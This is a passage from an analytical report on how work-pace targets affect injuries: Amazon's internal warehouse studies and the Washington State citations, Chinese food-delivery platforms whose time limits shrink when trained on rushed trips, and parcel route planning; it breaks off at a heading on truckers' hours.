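Amazon's internal studies became public through a legal dispute in Washington State. An Amazon employee mentioned them while testifying, and Sanders's majority staff on the Senate HELP Committee then asked the company for them by name. Pages 67 to 96 of the staff's December 2024 report describe what Amazon provided. The staff received eight internal documents, no emails or messages, and nothing from the first months of the largest study, so they had to reconstruct many of Amazon's reasons. The committee's *Appendix C* reproduces the company's papers, some of which support only weaker conclusions than the report draws.

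Amazon replies that injuries fell as its deliveries got faster, and that they would have risen if speed caused injuries. It attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers. If that is right, deliveries could speed up without anyone picking faster, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of handling more items per hour.

### The fall in injuries in 2020

Injury rates in Amazon's North American fulfillment centers dropped suddenly in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and were about 40 percent lower than in 2019. In May the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team included statisticians, safety staff and two university experts on musculoskeletal disorders. It analyzed 42 variables for about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks.

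Amazon had changed several things at once. In early March it stopped monitoring rates and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off. On March 18 it paused discipline for slow work and for mistakes. It also raised pay, spaced workers farther apart, and replaced its first-aid rooms with medics who came to the workstation. In Soteria's model, unlimited time off accounted for the largest share of the fall in injuries, followed by the mobile medics and the pause in discipline. According to the model, starting the time off and the pause a little earlier, in the ninth week of the year, would have cut the probability of injury by 42 percent.

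The team estimated the effect of most of these policies by comparing injuries before and after each one began. This method works well when one thing changes at a time, but Amazon made seven changes in eight weeks. The pandemic also changed what customers ordered and who was working. The share of workers aged 18 to 24 rose from 23 to 32 percent, and the team thought the younger workforce had helped keep injuries low.

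Some of the fall may have come from people reporting less. The team suspected that fewer people reported minor pains once they had to do so at their workstation instead of in a private room. This affects recordable injuries less, because they need more than first aid. Recordable injuries fell 25 percent, from 7.2 per 100 full-time workers in the first 11 weeks of 2020 to 5.4 in the next 29 weeks.

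In another group of Amazon warehouses, workers could not lose their jobs over attendance or speed, so the pause in discipline changed little. Injuries there still fell by about 20 percent. If the other fulfillment centers would have had the same drop anyway, an injury rate set at 100 would have fallen to 80. It actually fell to 60, a further drop of 25 percent that the special policies could explain. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but half of the headline drop is probably not due to the relief from discipline.

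The team also looked for signs of fatigue and found none. Only 16 percent of injuries with a recorded time happened in the last two and a half hours of a shift, fewer than the team expected if injuries were spread evenly. But a quarter of the records had no time, and a strain that builds up over weeks is hard to assign to a particular hour.

### Write-ups and time off

In robotic warehouses, workers with no write-ups had a 0.51 percent chance of injury. The chance was 1.02 percent after a first written warning for slow work and 1.2 percent after a second or final one. The Senate HELP Committee correctly presents this as confirmation that discipline for slow work is connected with injuries, but either could lead to the other. A picker with a sore shoulder might slow down, get a warning, and report the injury the following week. New workers may also be both slower and more likely to get hurt.

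Quality warnings, which workers get for mistakes, partly test whether warnings cause injuries by making people hurry. They should make people work more slowly and carefully, so if hurrying were the cause, they should not raise the risk. But the chance of injury after a quality warning was 1.1 percent, about the same as after a speed warning. Soteria's analysts thought both kinds caused stress and fear of dismissal. Both may instead go to people who are already struggling. A better test would use Amazon's weekly ranking to compare workers just inside the slowest 5 percent with those just outside it, since the two groups are nearly alike except for the discipline.

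The finding on time off is weaker. Soteria reported that each additional 15 hours of flexible time reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 percent. For a typical full-time woman, the estimated likelihood fell from 1 percent with no time left to 0.85 percent with five hours each of vacation, paid leave and unpaid leave. Soteria says the underlying statistics are "not a causal model," but the committee concludes that giving workers more time off would reduce injuries.

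The model uses the hours of time off a worker has left, not the hours Amazon granted. Workers in pain may use up their time off before they report an injury, so a low balance could be a sign of the injury instead of its cause. The model adjusts for age and time in the job, but not for earlier pain.

The model's coefficients also differ greatly among the three kinds of leave. Adding five hours of each kind lowers the odds of injury by about 16 percent in total, and nearly all of that comes from vacation and paid leave. Adding fifteen hours of unpaid leave alone lowers the odds by little more than 1 percent. Yet the team wanted Amazon to expand unpaid leave. The team also warned that cutting the quarterly allowance from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reports by 25 percent, but this model does not support that forecast.

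### From fewer injuries to more picks

Soteria first recommended that Amazon keep its pause on disciplining workers for being too slow and test several levels of unpaid time off. Amazon's leaders refused in 2020 and asked for more detailed proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity." Another team audited Soteria's methods two years later, so the flaws it found cannot have been the reason for the refusal.

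The team then suggested disciplining the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5 percent. Amazon did this when it resumed speed discipline in October 2020, but later returned to 5 percent. An August 2020 paper also records approval for workers to earn unpaid time off weekly from 2021. Amazon's statement that it never used the Soteria paper seems too strong, as does the committee's statement that it saw no evidence that the company carried out any of the recommendations.

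The larger change was in the question. A team that wants fewer injuries without losing output would solve this problem:

minimize inj(*x*) subject to output(*x*) ≥ *Q*

where *x* stands for everything managers can adjust, inj(*x*) is the predicted likelihood of injury, and *Q* is the output the company needs. Soteria's analysts instead wrote down this one:

maximize rate × hours × headcount subject to inj(*x*) ≤ *t*

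where *t* is the highest likelihood of injury the company will accept. They let the program choose eight quantities, including the pick rate, the number of write-ups, the staffing level and the balance of unpaid time off. Two further conditions kept each quantity within a set range and kept the pick rate close to what a second model predicted people would achieve under the chosen conditions.

The two problems can describe the same trade-off, but a safety improvement has different effects in each. Suppose the risk of injury is proportional to pace and stands at 0.5 percent when people pick 282 items an hour. Better shelves then cut the risk of each pick by a fifth. In the first problem, output stays the same and the risk falls to 0.4 percent. In the second, the program raises the pace to about 353 items an hour, which brings the risk back to 0.5 percent, so the company gets the whole benefit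 of the shelves.

This follows whenever a faster pace raises both output and risk. A plan that left the risk below *t* could not be the best one, because the program could score higher by speeding people up a little. But if something else limits the pace first, such as how fast people can physically work, some of the safety gain remains.

A constraint on injuries protects workers only if its limit, *t*, is low enough. Setting *t* at the current level of injury makes that level permanent. Soteria calculated the best pace for many values of *t*, so leaders could have chosen a lower one. The paper's example, however, kept the risk for pickers in robotic warehouses at 0.5 percent to find how much faster they could work.

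| | At the time | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Picks per hour | 283 | 341 |
| Balance of unpaid time off, hours per quarter | 7.4 | 52.7 |
| Staff, as a share of the maximum | 79% | 100% |
| Workers written up | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Voluntary time off, hours per week | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Hours worked per day | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Fullness of storage bins | 82% | 80% |

The eighth quantity, a score for keeping people apart, rose from 90 to 92 percent.

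The proposal would have restored a good deal of slack by adding staff and time off, and used it to support a 20 percent faster pace. It also required eight times as many write-ups, even though the same paper linked write-ups to a doubled risk of injury. The current write-up rate was unusually low because of the pause in discipline, but the proposed rate of 4.3 percent was still above the 3.2 percent before the pandemic. The program could include more write-ups because the other changes offset their predicted effect on injuries.

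If each worker's risk stayed the same, a warehouse with 26 percent more people would have about 26 percent more injuries. Its output would rise by a little over half, so it would have fewer injuries per item, but its workers would be no safer.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. The proposed balance of unpaid time off was larger than the 40 hours Amazon then granted per quarter. For packers, the same method suggested a pace 2.3 times as fast with no added risk. The team admitted that this was not feasible for every packing job, because its data treated all packers alike. The paper also gives 0.5 percent as a daily likelihood of injury, but this was probably a weekly figure, since a daily one would mean about 100 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, more than three times the overall rate at Amazon's fulfillment centers. The committee saw no sign that Amazon adopted the plan.

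### Job rotation at the Kent warehouse

From April to June 2021, Soteria tested job rotation at a robotic warehouse in Kent, south of Seattle. Earlier research had suggested a limit of 1,900 picks per shift. For simplicity, the warehouse instead tried to limit picking to about three-quarters of a worker's shift by moving pickers to another job. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50 percent compared with the first 13 weeks of the year, and Amazon's analysts found the difference from other robotic warehouses statistically significant.

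In the same analysis, five robotic warehouses outside the test had larger drops in their injury rates over the same weeks, and the rate more than doubled at six others. When rates vary this much from one quarter to the next, a 50 percent drop at one warehouse is weak evidence that what it was testing worked.

The Senate HELP Committee reports that rotation reduced the pick rate only temporarily, and that actual rates ended higher than they began. The data in Appendix C contradict this. The average rate was 301 picks an hour in early March, 261 in early June and 264 in early July. Even the most experienced pickers slowed from 304 to 277. An adjusted rate for experienced pickers did rise, from 307 to about 330 according to the Kent managers. It estimates how fast these pickers would have worked if the bins had been less full.

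That rise is doubtful too. In late April the managers changed the adjustment formula, and the adjusted rate dropped from 338 to 307 in one week while the actual rate stayed at 302. They measured their claimed improvement from the lower figure. Fuller bins and a wave of new workers may well explain much of the slowdown, as they argued, but the data do not establish that rotation played no part in it.

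An Amazon paper on how to evaluate the pilot properly proposed comparing Kent's pickers with workers whose jobs did not rotate, or comparing Kent with a weighted mix of similar warehouses. Amazon considered tests at eight more sites in 2022. It has since said publicly that it uses some job rotation, but the committee could not establish a link to this pilot.

### A limit of 1,940 picks

In Project Elderwand, Amazon's ergonomists proposed a limit on picks, which would reduce each worker's total strain rather than spread it among more people, as rotation does. They used a digital model of the human body to estimate the total compression on a picker's lower back over a ten-hour shift. Compression passed the recommended level at between 1,690 and 1,940 picks, depending on posture and how pickers used their step ladders. The ergonomists chose 1,940 as the limit, or about 216 picks an hour over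 nine working hours. In August 2021, pickers in robotic warehouses averaged 2,398 picks a shift. Every picker in a robotic warehouse who spoke to the committee was expected to exceed 216 picks an hour.

Elderwand's software was meant to enforce the limit with breaks. After half an hour, it would offer a break to anyone picking faster than 216 items an hour. After another 15 minutes, it would suggest that they slow down, and at the end of the hour it would impose a break long enough to bring their average down to the limit. Someone working at the network's average pace would have rested for about 11 minutes in each hour. A warehouse would have needed about 24 percent more picking hours to pick the same number of items.

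The ergonomists estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. But that is just the reduction in picks:

(2,398 − 1,940) / 2,398 = 0.191

That answer is right only if injury risk is proportional to the number of picks. Elsewhere, the same paper estimates that every additional 100 picks per shift raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. By that estimate, removing 458 picks would cut the risk by only about 3 to 4 percent.

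Neither figure comes from counting injuries. The smaller one is the increase in back compression as a share of the recommended maximum, presented as an increase in risk. A small reduction in compression could prevent many injuries or hardly any, depending on how close people are to what their backs can tolerate. The committee also wrongly reports that pickers exceeded the recommended compression by up to 41 percent. In the paper, 41 percent is how far the average number of picks exceeded the lower end of the range. The paper's slope implies that compression exceeded the recommended level by about 6 percent at most.

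Amazon's researchers planned a trial that would impose the limit on all pickers at 25 warehouses for four months and compare those sites with similar warehouses. Choosing the sites at random would have dealt with most of the problems in the earlier studies. But they designed the trial to detect a 20 to 25 percent fall in musculoskeletal disorders. If the true effect was 4 percent, the trial would very probably have missed it, and Amazon could have read the result as evidence that the limit did nothing.

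Amazon got no further than a pilot at a single warehouse, which was meant to look for disruption to operations and was too small to measure injuries. Amazon now says the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness in Washington said, more narrowly, that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. Without enforcement, the pilot could not test whether fewer picks would prevent injuries. Amazon could also have lowered expected rates without the software.

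The company kept the existing program that Elderwand would have modified. It offers workers 30 seconds of stretching or breathing exercises once an hour, and the Elderwand paper states that the program had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

### The finding that faster workers were hurt less

Another Amazon team compared monthly averages for productivity and injuries from January 2017 to April 2022. In robotic warehouses, the correlation between items processed per hour and recordable injuries was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In Amazon's other types of warehouse, it was weak or absent. An Amazon witness later objected that the analysis ignored changes over time and in workers' experience. The objection is sound, since a busy December brings both more items and more inexperienced staff.

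In 2022 Soteria proposed a more direct way to slow the work in robotic warehouses, which was to add a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot delivers the next set of shelves. If a picker takes two items from each set at 13 seconds per item, and the robots now arrive without a pause, a 10-second gap would lower the rate from 277 items an hour to 200. The gap would also let pickers rest between bursts of lifting, as walking used to do.

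Amazon's head of workplace health and safety had asked Core AI, a team of economists and scientists at the company, to audit Soteria's work. Core AI examined about 10 million worker-days of picking and 14 million of stowing at 58 warehouses between May 2020 and March 2022. It found that faster workers were injured less often. After adjusting for age, experience, sex and warehouse, people who handled 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who handled 100.

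Faster workers can have lower injury rates than slower ones even if working faster makes everyone less safe. Suppose sturdy, skilled pickers handle 250 items an hour and have 5 injuries a year per 100 workers, while others handle 150 and have 7. If handling another 50 items an hour would add two injuries a year per 100 workers in either group, a higher target would still hurt both.

Core AI recognized the problem and suggested in its paper that slower workers may have more "frailty", a statistical term for a person's underlying likelihood of injury. The committee accuses the team of blaming workers for their injuries, and the word understandably caused offense. But if frailty explains the pattern, the pattern is not proof that speed is safe. When asked whether its results meant that Amazon could safely raise the pace, the team said they did not.

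The paper lists further limits. Core AI had no data on the rates Amazon expected, so it could not tell whether people under a high target rushed and got hurt. It also could not follow individuals from one day to the next, so someone who slowed down because of an injury and reported it that day would appear as a slow worker who got hurt. The team wrote that only an experiment could credibly measure the effect of changing the pace.

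To better isolate the effect of speed on injuries, Core AI also used days when a warehouse was unexpectedly busy or quiet, which change a worker's pace for reasons largely unrelated to the worker's health. With this method, the link between speed and safety shrank and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The range of uncertainty was wide. For pickers, working 10 items an hour slower could mean anything from 0.31 fewer recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers to 0.58 more.

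Slowing pickers from their average pace to Elderwand's limit would cut their rate by about 50 items an hour. If the effect grows in proportion, Core AI's results are consistent with anything from 1.6 fewer injuries per 100 workers to 2.9 more. The fulfillment centers had about 7 recordable injuries per 100 workers before the pandemic, so the study cannot rule out a reduction of more than a fifth. It also compares pace with injuries on the same day, which may show whether hurrying causes accidents but provides little evidence about injuries that develop over months, such as tendon damage.

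Timed gaps that were 10 seconds longer were associated with about 0.2 fewer recordable injuries per 100 pickers but about 0.2 more per 100 stowers. Core AI concluded that longer gaps were unlikely to help overall, and Amazon dropped Soteria's proposed test. A trial limited to pickers would still have been reasonable, since pickers were Soteria's main concern.

Core AI suggested testing more paid breaks or more unpaid time off instead, again on the condition that productivity not suffer much. In 2023 Amazon tested a cheaper measure, holding short safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for people in their first six months, and concluded that this reduced their musculoskeletal disorders. Workers told the committee that they could not follow the lifting advice in the videos and still make their rate.

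None of these studies settles whether speed causes injury. The best reason to think that picking faster causes more strains is still that each pick loads the back again, and Amazon's own ergonomists accept repetition as a risk factor. Ravindran and colleagues' finding that minor injuries rise more at robotic warehouses during busy seasons also supports this. How many injuries a given reduction in pace would prevent is still unknown. Estimates range from almost none to about a fifth, and a large enough randomized trial could have narrowed that range.

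### The Washington citations

State inspectors had to prove that the work was hazardous, but they did not need a precise estimate of that kind. The state's first citation, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Citation and Notice of Assessment* (2021), set a $7,000 penalty over a warehouse in DuPont. In March 2022 the department fined Amazon $60,000 over the Kent warehouse, this time for a willful violation, meaning that the company knowingly put workers at risk. According to the department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022), inspectors found that 10 of the 12 work processes they evaluated created a serious hazard for backs, shoulders, wrists or knees, and they blamed repeated lifting and twisting at too fast a pace.

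A further case at a delivery station in Sumner brought the number of citations from 2021 and 2022 to four. Amazon appealed all four and sued in federal court over the state's demand that it fix the hazards while the appeals were pending. A federal judge ruled in March 2023 that this demand did not violate the company's right to due process, as GlobeSt's *Federal Court Rules Amazon Can't Delay Warehouse Safety Upgrade* (2023) reports. The judge did not decide whether the citations were correct.

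The appeals went to the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, a state agency that reviews the department's decisions. Judge Stephen Pfeifer began hearing the case in July 2023. Amazon presented evidence about its safety programs as well as its pace. Karen Gambrel, who worked at Kent, testified that employees had monthly training in lifting, bending and turning, and that managers told them to report pain early. The state doubted that training could help much at the required speed. Inspectors wrote in a later citation in Sumner that the pace made it "impractical" to follow Amazon's advice on safe lifting (quoted in The Columbian's *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*).

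Pfeifer also heard the arguments over the internal studies. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified in October 2023 that Soteria had not adequately accounted for other influences on injuries, and he disputed that pausing discipline had caused injuries to fall in 2020. Nichols had joined Amazon nearly two years after the project began and knew its early history mainly from documents, but his statistical criticism doesn't depend on firsthand knowledge of that period.

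In July 2024 Pfeifer threw out all four citations. The public first learned the reasons from Amazon, which received the full ruling while the board was still redacting the public version. The company said in a statement reported by Insurance Journal (2024) that the case failed for lack of evidence. In its later reply to the Senate report, Amazon added that the department had not shown that the pace of work was hazardous, and that the judge had acknowledged the company's safety programs.

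By this account, the state failed to prove its case, but the ruling did not establish that the pace was safe. Core AI had declined to draw that conclusion from data on millions of worker-days. The ruling also covered only particular jobs at three sites. It still seriously weakens the claim that Amazon's pace is known to be dangerous, because the judge ruled after weeks of testimony from ergonomists and other experts, with the company's own studies before him.

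The board upheld the decision in October 2024. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the board held that Amazon had not put its workers at increased risk of injury, a stronger finding than a lack of proof. The department planned to appeal to a superior court, which could try the case again on the same record.

While the trial over the four fines was under way, the department cited Amazon again, over a warehouse in Spokane. A company spokesperson quoted in The Columbian's *Amazon fined again by WA safety regulators over Spokane warehouse work* said the department relied on the earlier citations to argue that the new violation was willful. If those citations were overturned, the state would need other evidence that Amazon knew the work was dangerous.

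## Delivery systems that shorten the time allowed

Like pickers, couriers who hurry may injure themselves, but they may also hit pedestrians. Delivery companies set a time limit for each order or a number of stops for each shift. The slack is the time a courier can lose to red lights, slow kitchens and elevators without falling behind.

The slack in delivery deadlines can shrink even if nobody decides to cut it, because the software uses records of past deliveries to predict how long a new one will take, and those records include trips on which couriers broke traffic laws to avoid a penalty. The best-known example is food delivery in China, where the main platforms have been Meituan and Ele.me (now Taobao Flash Sale).

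### From an order to a deadline

Meituan's couriers deliver more than 60 million orders a day, according to *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024). Most of the paper's authors work for the company.

The platform has to predict the delivery time at checkout, before any courier has the order. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UME*, describe a prediction model that Meituan uses in its international service. Its inputs include the distance, the number of idle riders, the restaurant's average preparation time and past traffic speeds in the area.

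A predicted delivery time can include a buffer. Meituan trained one model with a penalty of 1.8 for each minute late and 1.2 for each minute early, according to a summary of Meituan Technology Team's *Deep Learning-Based ETA Estimation in Meituan's Delivery System*. Under the newsvendor rule, the best prediction is then a time that 60 percent of deliveries would meet, because 1.8 / (1.8 + 1.2) = 0.6. The platform adds further minutes for long, expensive or unpredictable orders.

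Every 30 seconds, Meituan's dispatch system assigns new orders across a whole city in three steps:

1. It plans the route each nearby courier would take with the new order added. It sorts the orders by predicted arrival time, inserts each pickup and drop-off where it costs least, and then moves late stops forward and early ones back. Two constraints apply: a courier must collect food before delivering it and cannot carry more than a set load.
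2. It scores each pairing of courier and order on measures such as added distance and expected lateness.
3. It chooses the set of assignments with the best total score. At lunchtime, one courier may carry five orders.

The dispatch system usually offers an order to a courier before the food is ready. *Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025) analyzes Meituan data in which the platform first offers an order about 4 minutes after the customer places it, while the restaurant needs an estimated 12 minutes to prepare it. This saves time if the estimate is right, but if the kitchen is slow, the courier has to wait, which delays every other order they are carrying.

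Meituan's system allows for slow kitchens by considering the worst outcomes as well as the average one, and it gives the worst outcomes more weight at lunchtime and in extreme weather. It measures the risk of poor delivery performance, such as lateness, but not the risk of a crash.

The system uses couriers' past behavior in several places. The route planner learns its objective from the distance, time and complexity of routes that couriers took, and from the couriers' preferences. If couriers often visit two addresses in an order that is quick only for someone riding against traffic, the planner can learn that order. Another model learns from experienced couriers which deliveries to group. The system also compares its performance with targets, which it calculates by adding an adjustment to the historical average for each city and time of day.

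Liang and colleagues report that average delivery time fell by 21 percent between 2019 and 2022, and distance per order fell from 2 to 1.5 kilometers. Orders per full-time courier rose by 109 percent. If the fall in distance applied equally to full-time couriers, each rode about 60 percent farther a day, so their working day could have become more dangerous even if the average order became safer. The software also doesn't account for all of the improvement, because daily orders doubled in the same period, and trips get shorter under any reasonable system when customers are closer together.

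### How a time limit can keep falling

Suppose a delivery takes 30 minutes on average when riders obey traffic law. Each month, the platform sets the time limit at the previous month's average plus 2 minutes. Riders lose pay when they are late, so they aim to arrive 4 minutes early in case an elevator is slow. No matter how recklessly they ride, they cannot average less than 22 minutes.

| Month | Time limit | Average delivery |
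|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 2 | 30 | 26 |
| 3 | 28 | 24 |
| 4 | 26 | 22 |
| 5 and later | 24 | 22 |

The rushed trips of the first month lower the second month's limit, which makes riders rush more. Until they reach their physical limit,

new limit = old limit − (riders' safety margin − platform's allowance)

A rider who obeys the law usually meets the first time limit but misses the second about half the time. By the fifth month, even the fastest riders have only 2 minutes to spare. The prediction model stays accurate throughout because it learns how long deliveries take under the pressure it helps create.

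The time limit falls more slowly when some riders refuse to rush. If half of all riders keep taking about 30 minutes, the limit settles at 30, but those riders are then late on about half their orders. If they quit or get fewer orders, more of the data will come from faster riders and the limit will fall again. Riders interviewed for *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) believed that the platform sent more work to faster couriers, and the paper's analysis of order data partly supports them.

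### Ways to stop it

In the example, the limit stops falling if the platform's allowance is at least as large as the riders' safety margin. With an allowance of 4 minutes, the limit stays at 34 minutes and riders can average 30 minutes without breaking the law.

The platform could also set a minimum time for each route, calculated from legal speeds, ordinary waits at lights and the time needed to climb stairs. This constraint would hold regardless of the latest data. Another option is to remove unlawful trips from the training data. A speed filter is easy to build because a 2019 Chinese standard limits electric scooters to 25 kilometers an hour, but it would miss riders who run red lights below that speed.

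A third approach would use the prediction to inform customers rather than to punish riders. Riders would then need a smaller margin, and if they slowed down, the next predictions would get longer. Stopping the clock for delays outside riders' control would also reduce the margin they need. *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) proposes a system in which customers tell the platform how much extra delay they can accept, and that time serves as the buffer.

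Companies have a commercial reason to keep promises tight. *Speedy framework for sharpening promise time estimates in subsame day delivery* reports that when Amazon researchers tested narrower delivery slots for 21 days, the number of items sold rose by 0.17 percent, a small gain that a large retailer would still want. Meituan, however, loosened its objective during the pandemic. Liang and colleagues report that in places with too few couriers, it aimed to complete orders even if they arrived late.

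### The 2020 investigation

In September 2020 the state-owned Chinese magazine Renwu published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", based on six months of research and interviews with about 30 riders. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about China, published an English translation.

A former Meituan station manager told the magazine that the maximum time for a three-kilometer delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing saw the limit for two kilometers drop from 32 minutes to 30. Gig riders who were even a minute late lost half their fee for the order. Full-time riders worked for local stations, which generally had to keep late orders to 3 percent or less. The lowest-ranked tenth of stations in each region risked closure.

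Riders described breaking traffic laws to keep up. One in Shanghai rode against traffic on almost every order and estimated that this saved five minutes each time. Another thought that obeying every traffic law would halve the orders he could deliver. A rider named Zhu Dahe (a pseudonym) obeyed the law at first and lost pay every day for lateness. After he got used to riding against traffic, he was rarely late.

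Riders also lost time at stops, and no one else in the delivery chain could make it up. Riding three kilometers takes about 7 minutes at 25 kilometers an hour, so a 38-minute limit seems generous for a single order, but a rider with five orders has ten stops, and in heavy rain some riders carried more than five. One rider waited 40 minutes for a restaurant to cook a soup. At a 74-story tower in Chongqing, delivery workers could use only one elevator, and the trip up and down took about half an hour.

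The article gives good evidence that limits fell and that penalties made riders rush, which are two steps of the loop. The third step is that data from rushed trips shortened the next limits. Synced (2019) reported that Meituan tracked couriers' movements and used their delivery times to predict arrivals, which makes the loop plausible. But better grouping of orders and more riders near each restaurant would also have shortened delivery times, and managers may have cut the limits deliberately. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the reduction in limits came from unsafe riding.

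The accident figures are weaker evidence. Renwu cites Shanghai police data showing roughly one delivery rider killed or injured every two days in the first half of 2017, and 155 casualties in Chengdu in 2018. Sun Ping, a researcher who had studied riders for years, told the magazine that shrinking time limits must be the most important cause. The counts confirm that many people were hurt, but without the number of riders or the distance they rode, they can't show whether the risk per trip was rising. They also include no comparison with riders under looser limits.

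Both companies responded within about a day. According to Sixth Tone, Ele.me promised not to punish couriers with good records for late deliveries and let customers offer an extra five or ten minutes, which many people criticized as shifting the responsibility to customers. Meituan apologized and promised eight more minutes per delivery, lower penalties and longer limits in dangerous weather, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020).

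If the platform adds eight minutes to every new prediction, the extra time is permanent. But if it adds them only once and keeps learning from rushed trips, a limit that falls by 2 minutes a month will return to its previous length after four months.

### From guidance to agreements

In July 2021 China's market regulator and six other bodies told food delivery platforms not to judge riders by "the strictest algorithm" and to relax time limits where appropriate. Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. They require work-dispatch platforms to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay, hours and penalties. Neither document set a definite limit for the dispatch software, such as a minimum time that riders must be allowed for a given distance.

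Platforms mostly ran their own pilots. Zhao (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场* ("Late fines for riders end"), reports that there was no common standard or regular monitoring, and that changes varied widely between platforms and cities. Companies that acted first feared losing out to those that did not.

Meituan began to replace fines for full-time riders in 2022. In December 2024 it started testing a points system for gig riders in the city of Quanzhou, and by June 2026 the system covered the whole country. Riders lose points for late deliveries and gain them for punctual ones. Those whose scores fall too low must take training or stop accepting orders for a time.

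The national trade union federation announced in November 2026 that 18 delivery, trucking and ride-hailing platforms had signed agreements on their algorithms and work rules, covering more than 25 million workers. Under these agreements, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale have ended fines for late deliveries. The federation plans a second round of talks in individual cities and a system to monitor compliance.

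Riders can still lose income for late deliveries after a platform ends fines. A suspended rider earns nothing, and late deliveries lower the service scores that Taobao Flash Sale uses to award extra pay. In the example, a system like this probably shrinks the riders' safety margin, but the time limit keeps falling as long as that margin exceeds the platform's allowance.

Other changes extend the time limit itself. A Tianjin rider quoted in Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) said that orders with a usual limit of 30 minutes got about 50 in heavy rain. Since July 2026, apps in parts of Suzhou have recorded each wait at a red light and added it to the rider's limit, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). The three largest platforms have promised to test this in Beijing.

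Meituan also has an older method, which adds the average waiting time at each junction to the deadline. A rider who runs the light still gets that allowance and gains a minute. If the app instead adds only the actual wait, a rider who stops has just as much time left to finish the delivery. Stopping still delays the rider's next order, so riders paid per delivery keep some reason to hurry.

Meituan reminds riders to rest after 8 hours and logs them out after 12, according to Yunfei (2026), in *美团推进算法治理优化* ("Meituan improves algorithm governance"). Only time with an order in progress counts, so a rider who waits between orders can be out for more than 12 hours. In 2025 the company spent 70 million yuan on about 1.28 million rewards for obeying traffic rules, or roughly 55 yuan ($8) each.

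### Whether riders are safer

Independent evidence does not yet show that these changes have reduced accidents. The published results come mostly from the platforms and state media, and they measure service. China Ningbo Net's *算法治理落地* ("Algorithm governance takes effect", 2026) reports that in some of the cities that tested ending fines for late orders, the share of late orders rose by only about 0.8 percent and complaints fell by 12 percent.

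These figures should reassure customers, but they don't make clear whether riders are safer. If riders had slowed down much under the same time limits, many more orders would have been late. Riders may have barely slowed down, or the platforms may have given them more time or saved time elsewhere. Meituan says that riders' waits at restaurants fell by 18 percent in one pilot, which would let them ride more slowly and still arrive on time.

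Riders report less pressure. Luo Jiankang told China Ningbo Net that he no longer panics at red lights. Huang Lixiang, who was usually on time anyway, felt calmer but still wanted another 5 to 10 minutes per delivery. Interviews like these give reason to expect fewer crashes, but they don't show whether crashes have fallen.

A better test is possible because Meituan introduced the points system in some cities before others. Researchers could use hospital or insurance records to compare injuries per million deliveries in early and late cities, before and after each change. They would also need to count injured pedestrians, who do not appear in a platform's records of its riders.

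### Parcel routes

Parcel companies plan most of a driver's day in advance. The number of stops that fit into a route is roughly

stops = (shift − breaks − loading and travel to and from the area) / average time per stop

where the time per stop includes the drive from the previous one. Take a ten-hour shift with a 30-minute meal break and an hour for loading and travel. That leaves 510 minutes, or 170 stops at 3 minutes each. If parking is scarce and each stop takes 20 seconds longer than planned, the driver ends the day 57 minutes behind. Skipping the meal recovers 30 of them. The rest has to come from working late, driving faster or double-parking.

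The software can treat the break as a constraint and still leave no time for it, because the constraint applies only to the planned schedule. Two ten-minute detours to a toilet also take as long as about seven delivery stops, and a route that leaves them out is planned as if the driver will not need a toilet or can find one on the way. In April 2021 Amazon apologized to US Representative Mark Pocan for denying that its workers urinate in bottles. It acknowledged that drivers have trouble finding restrooms because of traffic or rural routes, and called this an industry-wide problem.

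If drivers skip breaks to finish on time, a company that plans routes using only finishing times could add more stops. Similarly, a food delivery platform that uses data from rushed trips to set time limits could shorten the time it allows.

Amazon's delivery contractors, which it calls Delivery Service Partners, work only for Amazon. Some of them say its delivery quotas create unsafe conditions, according to Vice's *Amazon Third-Party Delivery Driver Injuries Increased 40 Percent in 2021*. Amazon expected one contractor to deliver 350 to 400 packages a day per van at peak times, according to Silicon UK's *Amazon Drivers Risk Increasing Number Of Injuries*. Over 8.5 hours, that is 77 to 87 seconds per package, including driving, though drivers often deliver several packages at one stop. Washington State has also cited Amazon over how fast drivers had to load their vans before their routes.

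*The Worst Mile* (2022), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated that drivers for Amazon's delivery contractors had 18.3 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2021. The rate was 13.3 a year earlier, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nearly 1 in 5 Amazon Delivery Contractors Injured in 2021* (2022). Amazon objected that the coalition had used records from only a small share of its contractors. That is a serious limitation, because the contractors that submitted records may differ from the rest, and the rate could change between years just because different contractors submitted them.

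The New York City Comptroller later found a much lower rate of 9.2 injuries per 100 employees among dozens of Amazon's contractors in 2023 and 2024. The two figures cover different companies, so they do not show that the rate halved. But 9.2 is close to the 2023 average of 9.7 for US couriers, which suggests that parcel delivery is dangerous at many companies and that Amazon's contractors are not necessarily much worse. None of these rates separates crashes from falls and strained backs, so they are poor evidence on whether route targets make people drive dangerously.

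### Truckers' hours

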